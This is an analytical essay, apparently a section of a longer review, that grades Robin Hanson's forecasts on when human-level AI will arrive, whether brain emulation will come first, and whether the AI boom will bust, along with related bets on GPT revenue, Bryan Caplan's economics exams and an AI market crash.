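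Bergal, who interviewed Hanson with a colleague, thought his late dates for human-level AI explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI. If human-level AI is two hundred years away, his advice is sensible, and even fifty years would leave some time to wait. But OpenAI released ChatGPT three years and two months after the interview. Someone who took that as the signal to enter the field and started a doctorate the following autumn would typically finish around 2028. If everyone had followed Hanson's advice, about a hundred people would have been working on these problems when the models arrived, and very few others would have been in training.

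Whether the tracking system would have given enough warning depends on what it tracked. Hanson suggested asking experts, problem by problem, what AI could and couldn't yet do. That would probably have given a warning in the early 2020s, as language models began solving problems on the list. He also had his own measure, ratings of how automated about 800 US occupations are. Over twenty years, the factors that predicted automation had barely changed, and changes in automation had almost no effect on employment or wages. Such ratings can change only after companies have adopted a technology, so their warning would have been late even if they worked perfectly.

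Part of Hanson's advice has aged better. He said that useful safety work usually needs a concrete design to examine, and researchers can now test real models for faults that earlier writers could only imagine. He also said it was fine to work immediately on existing problems, such as deepfakes and computer security. But he underestimated how soon the larger problems would look concrete to the people building the systems. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, presumably depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their answers don't prove the danger is real, but they show that concern about it was no longer limited to a hundred specialists.

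### What other forecasters expected

Hanson's dates were unusually late even when he gave them. A survey that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited in 2014 had a median of about 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting 2029 since 1999, and in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Neither date has arrived, so neither man has been proved right, but someone who planned around either date would have been much less surprised by the past four years than someone who planned around Hanson's.

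Recent forecasts of human-level AI vary at least as much with the definition as with the forecaster. The main ones come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, from Metaculus, and from the panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
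| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2116 | Machines could fully take over every human occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, on the same condition | The same |
| Metaculus, July 2026: "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and plays a difficult video game |
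| Metaculus, July 2026: first general AI | October 2032 | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car |

The first two rows contain the same kind of inconsistency that Hanson complained about in 2019. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, yet the researchers put the two events 69 years apart. Someone defending a century-scale forecast could quote the 2116 figure. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes it to show how much more conservative experts are than company executives. The same commenter says that superforecasters, who have an exceptional record at predicting world events, gave a median of 2081 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means something close to human-level AI. The institute's 2026 median of 2047 is more than three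 decades earlier, although the change may partly reflect different questions.

Metaculus gives the earliest dates because its tests are narrower. A system could pass all of them and still be unable to do much of what an office worker does in a week, let alone at a comparable cost. The institute's definition comes much closer to human-level AI, but it leaves out mainly physical work, where machines are furthest behind.

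The panel's median of 2050 also needs adjusting, because the experts gave only an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so their forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance by then, with even odds somewhat later. That forecast is between Hanson's and those of people who expect human-level AI within a few years.

Few economists expect human-level AI by the end of the decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. Even that scenario falls short of human-level AI. The median respondent in each of the five groups surveyed, including academic economists and the general public, still expected substantial advances by 2030.

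The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). It described a great upheaval in programming and concluded that nothing so far had settled the argument over whether human-level AI will arrive soon.

### Hanson's latest date

Hanson's clearest date for human-level AI, in his own words, is in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated collection of answers by several commentators. It was written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, so probably in 2022 or early 2023. Asked when a machine would match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain, Hanson gave a median of roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about the date, but "pretty sure" that it wouldn't happen in the next thirty years, and he offered to bet on it.

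A median of 2150 is about 240 years earlier than the 2392 implied by Hanson's survey, so he had evidently stopped treating the survey as a literal guide, if he ever did. In this answer he noted that people are paid far more than machines for their contribution to the economy, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. AI's share was tiny and rising very slowly, and he thought people should worry when it became large.

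With this measure, nobody has to guess what fraction of intelligence a researcher has solved. A system that impresses audiences but does little useful work barely changes it. But extrapolating the measure in a straight line repeats the old mistake. Suppose AI earns 0.01% of all income and its share doubles every year. After five years its share is still only 0.32%, which would look like nothing on most charts, and after ten it is just over 10%. The share at any one time is therefore of little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive unless one also knows how fast it is growing.

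Forecasters can reject that extrapolation without expecting human-level AI soon. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected it to take about thirty years, mainly because so much of what people do remains to be automated. One of them said that extrapolating from the share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, would give centuries. He found that method as unconvincing as extending recent progress to predict 2027 or 2030.

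Hanson's later statements are less definite. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says the economy will probably enter its next great acceleration "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue. The topic list for his February 2024 appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, includes "a several century innovation pause" and then "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". That range would be 2084 to 2114, somewhat earlier than 2150, but a topic heading isn't a forecast, and together the two headings suggest a discussion of whether AI would arrive before innovation stalled. Later that year he debated a critic who reports, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, that Hanson said AGI could take a hundred years and judged progress by how many human jobs machines had replaced.

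Hanson's forecast has therefore stayed at about a century, while the argument for it has changed from researchers' impressions of their fields to the slow growth of automation. The failure of the 2012 extrapolation removes the forecast's original support, but the date could still be correct. The date itself is rated "leaning against" because systems as capable as those of 2026 were much less likely to appear by then under Hanson's view than under one centred on the 2030s or 2040s. But no one has built human-level AI yet, and Hanson could still be right if physical work, or the remaining mental work, proves hard enough to automate.

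The most useful part of Hanson's later forecast is the claim that human-level AI won't arrive within thirty years, or before about 2052, because it can be checked within the lifetime of most people now alive, unlike his median of 2150. The institute's experts give about a 40% chance that AI will match strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. When asked about nearly the same thing, Hanson was willing to bet against it.

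## Did brain emulation arrive before other AI?

Nobody has emulated a human brain or built human-level AI in any other way, so strictly speaking the question is still open. Hanson (2008), in *Setting the Stage*, guessed that emulation would come before success by direct programming. An error in his expected date for either could reverse that order, and the evidence so far counts much more against his date for direct programming.

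### Why copying a brain looked easier

In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book, Hanson said that brain emulation requires computers fast and cheap enough to run it, detailed scans of a particular brain, and models of each type of brain cell. The scans have to record fine spatial and chemical detail, showing which types of cell are where and what they connect to. The models have to capture how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If the scan and cell models were good enough, engineers could combine them into a model that responds as the original brain would. Connected to artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it could hold a conversation. It would also remember having been the human a moment earlier, so somebody would have to convince it that it was the copy.

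Emulation appealed partly because people can track progress on all three requirements, whereas nobody knew how many insights de novo AI still needed. It also seemed to avoid the hardest question, how thinking works. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson compared it to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can guess how the program works and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one and run the program unchanged.

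Hanson gave another reason when he bet on the question with Joshua Fox. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated detailed adaptations to their surroundings, and the more of these a system has, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch. He thought the human mind was an extreme case, because the world economy has also adapted in detail to human minds, and that a new kind of mind that inherited these adaptations would have a large advantage over one whose designers had to reinvent them.

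The two men bet at even odds on which kind of AI would dominate first. They settle up when artificial minds of at least human level control more computing power than ordinary humans do, with human brains counted as computers. Hanson wins if emulations, or systems closely derived from them, control more of that power than other AI does. The loser pays the value at settlement of $3,000 invested in stock-market index funds at the time of the bet. They judge doubtful cases by whether the winning system is closer to the cell connections of a particular brain or to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the day. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms. But because the bet is about dominance, Hanson could still win if other AI reached human level first and emulations then spread faster.

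### From 2008 to the GPT-3 years

In 2008 Hanson thought emulation only slightly more likely than other AI to arrive first. The order mattered more to him by 2016, because his book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which emulations do almost all the work. The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) called a long wait for other AI one of the book's most important assumptions. It also relayed a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander that Hanson had rejected more rigorous surveys in favour of informal ones that fitted his view better.

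*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a short reference answer, gives Hanson's guess for emulation as within a century and a median of 2064 for Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for the field. Hanson's survey put de novo AI two to four centuries away, so emulation would come first even if it took the full century. According to the same answer, researchers tend to expect that the first human-level AI will not be an emulation.

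In the GPT-3-era essay that gave 2150 as his median date, Hanson still called emulation "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. This is compatible with thinking that emulation probably won't be first, because another kind of AI could precede both. For example, someone could give emulation a 40% chance, language models 35% and everything else 25%.

The essay also implies a later date for emulation. Its median date of 2150 is for human-level AI of any kind, including emulations, so emulation has at most an even chance of reaching human level at a competitive cost by then. He was also confident that no human-level AI would arrive before about 2052, which rules out most of the range he gave for emulation in 2008. He still put emulation slightly ahead of de novo AI, but only because he expected de novo AI to take a very long time too. He doesn't seem to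 have published a concession since then about which would come first.

Other forecasters were much less generous. Hanson made a second bet, with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, on whether emulations would come before de novo AI. Barnett posted the question on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance.

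### What researchers can emulate now

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a simulation produces the same outputs as the original brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it was missing.

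By this standard, no one has convincingly emulated even a worm. The table compares four animals, mostly using figures from the report. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded together in a living animal | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half | Crawling and simple responses |
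| Fruit fly | Over 125,000 | Complete brain | Tens of thousands | Circuit activity for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain's volume | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain's volume | Very small regions, in patients | No particular brain, only tests of computing at that scale |

The worm is the most discouraging case because it should be the easiest. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a virtual worm that crawls but, unlike a real worm, can't yet find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm, senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag.

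Progress has been slow partly because a connectome shows which neurons are connected but not what the connections do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside their direct connections. The worm has more than 300 such chemicals in one class alone, and most models leave them out.

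The fly has more than four hundred times as many neurons. Its complete brain connectome appeared in 2024, and models built from it have correctly predicted how some neurons respond when a fly feeds or grooms itself. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the start-up Eon Systems connected an emulation with 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons, to a virtual body that performed several behaviours. Its chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies says that the posts drew millions of views and surprised neuroscientists. It called for agreed standards for testing such claims.

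The details Eon published made the neuroscientists more critical. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the company had combined existing models of the brain and the body, but there seemed to be no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It was therefore unclear how the brain model could be controlling the legs. *The digital sphinx*, a paper written largely in response, gave a virtual fly's body the brain of a worm. After training by trial and reward, this combination also behaved convincingly. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain, since training can produce it with the wrong brain.

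Emulating the fly may also require modelling more than its brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which *Nature* published in June 2026. Earlier maps left out the brain's connections with the rest of the body. The new one suggests that local circuits spread through the body coordinate much of the fly's behaviour.

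The best mouse brain map, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced most of it, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The equivalent human map covers a similar volume with about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

### The cost of a human brain

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 in about forty years, halving roughly every five and a half years. If that continues, mapping a human brain will cost $100 billion in about 2060 and $1 billion in the mid-2090s. This is a rough guide because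 human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's, and the price may fall faster as AI takes over the tracing.

The cost of mapping a mouse brain depends heavily on that software. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy twenty electron microscopes for about five years. Paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer mistakes, so correction may now cost about as much as the imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, the total falls to perhaps half a billion dollars.

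Hardware is no longer the main reason that nobody has emulated a brain. The 2025 report estimates that simulating each mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory if the model neurons are fairly simple. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. AI companies already run larger clusters than that. However, the chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough, and more realistic neurons would need more memory.

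The main reason is a lack of data, especially on how living neurons behave. Researchers can take their time slicing and photographing a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. For mammals, physical limits may prevent this for a long time. Modellers would then have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

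Forecasts from within the field are longer for larger brains. A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* forecasts a wait of "likely a few decades".

### Why de novo AI pulled ahead

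Hanson's date for emulation has therefore held up better than his date for de novo AI. Sandberg's estimate of 2064 and the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades both fit his range of 2028 to 2068, although the early part of that range now looks very unlikely. The verdict on the date is "not yet testable". The verdict on the prediction that emulation comes first is "leaning against", and strongly so, because de novo systems already do a large share of what human minds do, while the most advanced emulation projects are still working on worms and flies. That prediction has not yet "failed", because the last part of the way to human-level AI could take many decades.

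If de novo AI comes first, that should damage Hanson's credibility less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2008 he gave emulation a 55% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 40%. De novo AI then had a 45% chance of coming first on Hanson's view and 60% on Yudkowsky's, a likelihood ratio of only four to three against Hanson. His later statements are harder to excuse, because by the GPT-3 period he had seen machines write passable essays while nobody had emulated a worm, and he still put emulation slightly ahead of language models.

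Part of the error was the comparison with old software. A programmer can write an emulator for an old computer because the manufacturer documented what every instruction does. Neurons have no such manual, and writing one is a large part of neuroscience. Copying a brain requires knowing which details of a cell matter, even if it may not require a theory of thought, and researchers still disagree about which details those are. It was reasonable to worry about this even in 2008, when the worm's connectome was already 22 years old and had not led to a working emulation.

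Hanson was closer to the truth about inheritance. Language models didn't have to reinvent everything in human minds, because they learned much of it from what people have written. A diary holds far too little information to reconstruct its author's brain, but the writing of millions of people holds much of what an employer would want from a mind. Developers could download this writing, a cheaper source of human detail than brain tissue.

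Another advantage of de novo AI was that unfinished versions are useful. A program that does a tenth of someone's job can earn money to pay for the next version. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that an emulation costing more to run than any human wage would have little direct value, and that investors rarely tolerate a decade of losses. His argument implies that emulation is hard to finance in stages. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Hanson counted growth in computing power in emulation's favour, but it helped de novo AI at least as much, and de novo AI had far more people ready to use it.

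### Could emulation still matter later?

The best defence of Hanson's interest in emulation is that it could still matter if other AI arrives first. In 2008 Carl Shulman asked Hanson whether a million copies of an emulated expert, running a thousand times faster than a human, could build a superhuman AI within a month. Very capable AI researchers might likewise bring emulation forward, but they would still need tissue, microscopes and living animals, and experiments with these can't run a thousand times faster.

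Some people hope that emulations could help with the arrival of advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers using them to multiply the work of trusted people during the critical period. That would require emulation to arrive before or during the transition, but it is currently behind other AI.

Hanson's defence is a different argument, about competition between technologies. In *The Age of Em* he gave at least a 30% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% without that condition. In a later blog post he raised the 5% to 80%, and said he would happily accept bets at odds implying a 50% chance.

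Hanson argued that a new technology seldom replaces an old one everywhere when both come in many varieties and have many uses. Steel has replaced wood in many structures, for example, but builders still use a lot of wood. Mental work is extremely varied, as are the minds and programs that do it. Software has been gaining on people mainly because computers keep improving and brains don't. An emulation would run on the same computers, so software would lose that advantage, and he expected emulations to win back many jobs that humans had already lost to software. He thought his book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

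Hanson's prediction covers the first D doublings of the economy after an emulation costs no more than the median human worker. He predicts that in that time there will be a period when more than X% of world income pays for the work of emulations, and that the book will be a useful guide during that period. The claim is loose, because Hanson gave no values for D and X and didn't say who would judge usefulness. Nobody can test it before cheap emulations exist, so it is "not yet testable".

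Even so, 80% looks too high, because several things have to happen together. If emulations have a 90% chance of ever becoming that cheap and a 90% chance of then earning a substantial share of income, and the book has a 90% chance of describing that period usefully, the combined chance is already down to 73%.

The second of these probabilities would be lower if other AI arrived before emulation. The claim doesn't require emulation to come first, but Hanson imagined emulations competing with a patchwork of specialised programs, and he dismissed as "pretty crazy" the idea that one team might find a way to build a system good at nearly all mental tasks. If de novo AI reaches human level around 2050 and emulation follows in 2064, the first emulations will compete with general systems that have had fourteen years to improve and become cheaper. Emulations could still earn a living where customers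 specifically want a human mind, but it is hard to see why that would be a large part of the economy.

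## Did the AI boom collapse, and how did the bets end?

Hanson's forecasts about human-level AI and emulation may take decades to settle, but events have already settled some of his claims about whether AI would make money.

In 2016, the year AlphaGo made deep learning famous, Hanson's *This AI boom will also bust* compared the technique to an innovation in pipes. An innovation that made every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth as much as the world spends on pipes, and most of the gain would come from small pipes, because they account for most of the value. An innovation that improved only the very largest pipes would produce dramatic demonstrations and press coverage but much smaller gains. Hanson thought deep learning was like the improvement to large pipes.

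His evidence came from people who worked with company data. He had tweeted an expert's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression, a simple and very old statistical method, on cleaned-up data. Almost everyone who had seen such projects from the inside agreed. Firms already had a lot of data they barely used. Often the data was in the wrong form, the department that held it wouldn't give up control, or a better prediction wouldn't have improved the decision much. A more accurate method didn't solve any of these problems. Deep learning also needed plentiful data and scarce specialists, so it suited only the biggest problems. Managers were pushing it onto small ones anyway because it was fashionable.

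Hanson thought this waste could cancel the gains. For example, if prediction is worth $100 billion a year, with $80 billion of that in small uses, making the large uses 50% more valuable adds $10 billion. Misusing the new method on small problems would cancel that gain if it reduced the value of those uses by an eighth.

He was arguing against forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that computers put 47% of American employment at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. If a change that large had begun, he argued, new applications should have been succeeding at an astonishing rate in many fields, but he was hearing the opposite. He allowed that self-driving cars might be an exception. But even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, the pace of automation would be historically normal. Automation would clearly exceed that pace only if it also displaced ten more occupations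 as large as driving in the same period.

Hanson concluded that deep learning couldn't "remake the world economy in two decades", a period that ends in 2036. He wrote that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it depended on such hopes, but he gave no date or odds.

### Why the small uses came to pay

In the LessWrong discussion of *This AI boom will also bust*, a reader who had spent the summer working on neural networks agreed with Hanson. The reader said that almost all the work had gone into getting good training data, and that with that data the older method would have done just as well, and faster. Another reader asked whether the boom would bust, or whether more general systems that needed less data and supervision would take over.

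The second reader came close to describing what happened. In 2016 each application usually needed its own data, its own model and people who knew how to build it. If that costs $200,000, only uses worth more than $200,000 justify it. The developer of a language model pays for the data and training once, and a customer can then use the model for perhaps $10 a month, so a use worth $11 a month is enough. The total data is far larger than in 2016, but the customer doesn't have to supply it.

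Hanson may well have been right about the typical business project of the time, but he wrongly assumed that deep learning would stay expensive to apply. Once the cost fell, deep learning became more like the innovation that improves pipes of every size.

### A billion dollars before 2025

In 2020, when OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3, Hanson bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The matching Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), resolved No, so he lost. The final forecast from its 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning.

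Hanson lost by a wide margin. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a prediction-market question, quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner on reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. If revenue doubled every six months throughout, OpenAI took in about $0.9 billion in 2023. Even counting only revenue from August 2023 onward, it would have passed Hanson's limit in the spring of 2024.

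OpenAI's revenue for 2024 as a whole was about $4.2 billion, judging by a headline listed in the *‘AI economics’ directory* that the company expected revenue to triple to $12.7 billion in 2025. The two years together total roughly five times the limit. A little of that revenue came from products other than the GPT models, but the total leaves out what Microsoft earned by selling the same models.

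Most of this money arrived in the last two years of the bet. Until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Hanson was probably winning comfortably.

How much the loss should count against Hanson depends on the odds. Someone who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Risking $100 to win $100 therefore makes sense only if you think your chance of winning is above 50%, while risking $100 to win $900 makes sense if you think it's above 10%. The Metaculus question gives the limit and the deadline but not the odds, so we can't tell from it how confident he was.

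### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Caplan, who had said he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it, tested AI on his own students' exams. ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, put the share of new technologies that promise far too much and deliver far too little at 95% or more, and saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, bet against him on these terms:

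- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five.
- The loser owes $500. Barnett paid his in January 2023, on terms adjusted for expected inflation.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If this happens to more than four exams, the bet is off.

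OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular authors had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on a simple supply-and-demand problem about licensing car mechanics. Barnett graded the exam separately, trying to be as picky as Caplan. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he thought GPT-4 had earned the A by a modest margin and wasn't yet sure that it could win him the bet.

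Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post about the exam, though friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. He therefore gave it the midterm from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan 2023) reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan wrote, and he compared himself to doubting Thomas.

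Caplan had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If *p* is the chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. At *p* = 0.5, which matches Caplan's forecast for 2029, that is 11%. After GPT-4 got its first A, Caplan didn't concede, but he put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15% and said he would need luck. That corresponds to a *p* of about 0.9, up from 0.5 three months earlier.

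Caplan wrote that base rates had failed him. A reader of the original bet had already warned that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint is right 95% of the time but misses every one that matters. The base rate is still a reasonable starting point if one updates it on new evidence. A 5% chance that AI is an exception means odds of 1 to 19. If an A within three months is thirty times as likely when AI is an exception as when it isn't, the odds become 30 to 19, or a probability of about 61%.

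Other readers pointed out that an A in economics is weak evidence that AI will be useful at work. Caplan remains sceptical of AI's larger effects. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agreed to pay Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk, $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Caplan must be more than 83% sure of winning for that to be a good bet.

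### The boom in October 2026

Two people bet directly on a crash. In Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stood to win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and to lose $5,000 if it didn't, so he broke even at a probability of one in six. A crash meant that at least two of three things had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
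- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sells less than $8.5 billion of data-centre products in any quarter.

A commenter on Remmelt and Marcus's bet worked out that by early 2026 both developers had passed their limits for both years. Only the condition on Nvidia could still be met, which wasn't enough for Remmelt to win, and Marcus asked for his money. The thresholds were so low that AI shares could have lost half their value without meeting any of the conditions.

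The boom has grown a great deal since then, though the most striking figures come from anonymous sources. The table shows the basis for each of the latest figures.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Basis of the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion, 2025 | Nearly $70 billion, September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $14 billion, February 2026 | Over $65 billion, end of July 2026 | One unnamed source |
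| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion, March 2026 | About $1.4 trillion, sought in September 2026 | Press report |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion, 2025 | About $725 billion, planned for 2026 | Company plans, added up by the *Financial Times* |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $47 billion, mid-2025 | $96 billion, quarter to July 2026 | Company accounts |

The earlier revenue figures come from OpenAI's finance chief, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and from Anthropic's blog. The later figure for OpenAI comes from Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and the one for Anthropic from Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). The Axios figure deserves some caution because it is far above the roughly $40 billion reported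 in August, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data showing that fast-growing software firms' growth rates typically drop by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. It estimates that OpenAI nevertheless grew by 200 to 300% in 2025 and Anthropic by about 800%. If the Reuters source is right, Anthropic then grew even faster, expanding about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026.

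Hanson's claim that the deep-learning boom would soon bust is rated "failed". Nearly ten years later, the industry is vastly larger, as he said it would be if he were wrong. His 2019 remark to AI Impacts that this boom looked like earlier ones is rated only "leaning against", because a collapse could still make it look better. The claim about remaking the economy by 2036 depends on output and jobs rather than AI companies' sales.

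### If a crash comes

Hanson still expects the AI boom to collapse. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (2025), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, he counted four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together. The first three stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end "soon". He evidently didn't count the 2022 fall in technology shares as the bust he had predicted.

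Three completed cycles are a small sample, and they don't suggest that the next crash will come "soon". The crashes were 44 and 27 years apart, which would put the next one anywhere from 2027 to 2044. The forecast also has no deadline, so it is "not yet testable".

There are better reasons to think a crash is possible. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, even using the anonymous figures. The comparison is rough because some of the spending is unrelated to AI, the buildings and chips will last for years, and many other companies earn money from AI. But much of the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Even a slowdown in growth could make share prices and construction fall sharply.

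Such a crash would support Hanson's view of financial markets, but it wouldn't by itself restore his argument about pipes, which was that most customers had little use for deep learning. Investors can lose a fortune on a product that customers want if they pay too much for it or build too much too soon. The internet, Hanson's own example, went on to have large effects after the crash of 2000, though more slowly than enthusiasts had promised.

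The 2016 argument would look better if customers left as well. Some of today's demand may depend on investors' money, because AI companies can sell below cost and many of their customers are start-ups. After a crash, prices might rise, and some users would decide they could do without the product. But the loss of customers would have to be enormous. If the anonymous figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose 90% of their revenue and still take in about $13.5 billion a year between them. That is more than thirteen times the total Hanson bet the GPT models wouldn't reach in over four years.

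## Has progress been gradual?

Revenue can grow this fast even if the technology behind it improves in small steps, as Hanson predicted it would. People mean several things when they call such progress gradual. They may mean that it is smooth, with no single advance putting AI far ahead of its earlier trend; that it is slow, with the whole change taking decades; or that it gives warning, with people able to see a small version of a large effect before the large one arrives.

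Smooth progress can be fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but the AI transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. Its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale throughout.

A jump can also be predictable well in advance. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile raised the record speed for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic from aeroplane speed to about 10,000 knots. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone watching rockets improve could have forecast this, because a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to travel that far.

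Hanson expects progress to be smooth because most innovation comes from small advances. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he used academic citations as a measure of innovation. In every field, most papers get few citations, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. Citations are an indirect measure, since they count how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improved a machine. Hanson also recalled that the record for the best locomotive forms a fairly smooth line from about 1800 onwards. He argued that even big insights take effect gradually because each needs many small ones.

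### How often technologies jump

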